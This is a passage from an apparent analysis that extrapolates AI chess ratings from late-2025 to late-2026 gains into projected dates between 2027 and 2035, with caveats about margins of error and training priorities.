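| November 2025 to February 2026 | 215 points in 3 months | January 2027 |
| November 2025 to November 2026 | 280 points in 12 months | mid-2029 |
| February to November 2026 | 65 points in 9 months | mid-2035 |

The first line would also have predicted a rating of about 2820 for November 2026, nearly 600 points above the actual 2243. The whole year is the most sensible of the three periods, but the ratings at both ends have margins of error of 150 points or more, so 2029 is only a rough guess. A company that trained its models seriously on chess could bring the date forward by years. The loss of chess ability after GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct suggests that the date could also be later if chess is not a priority.
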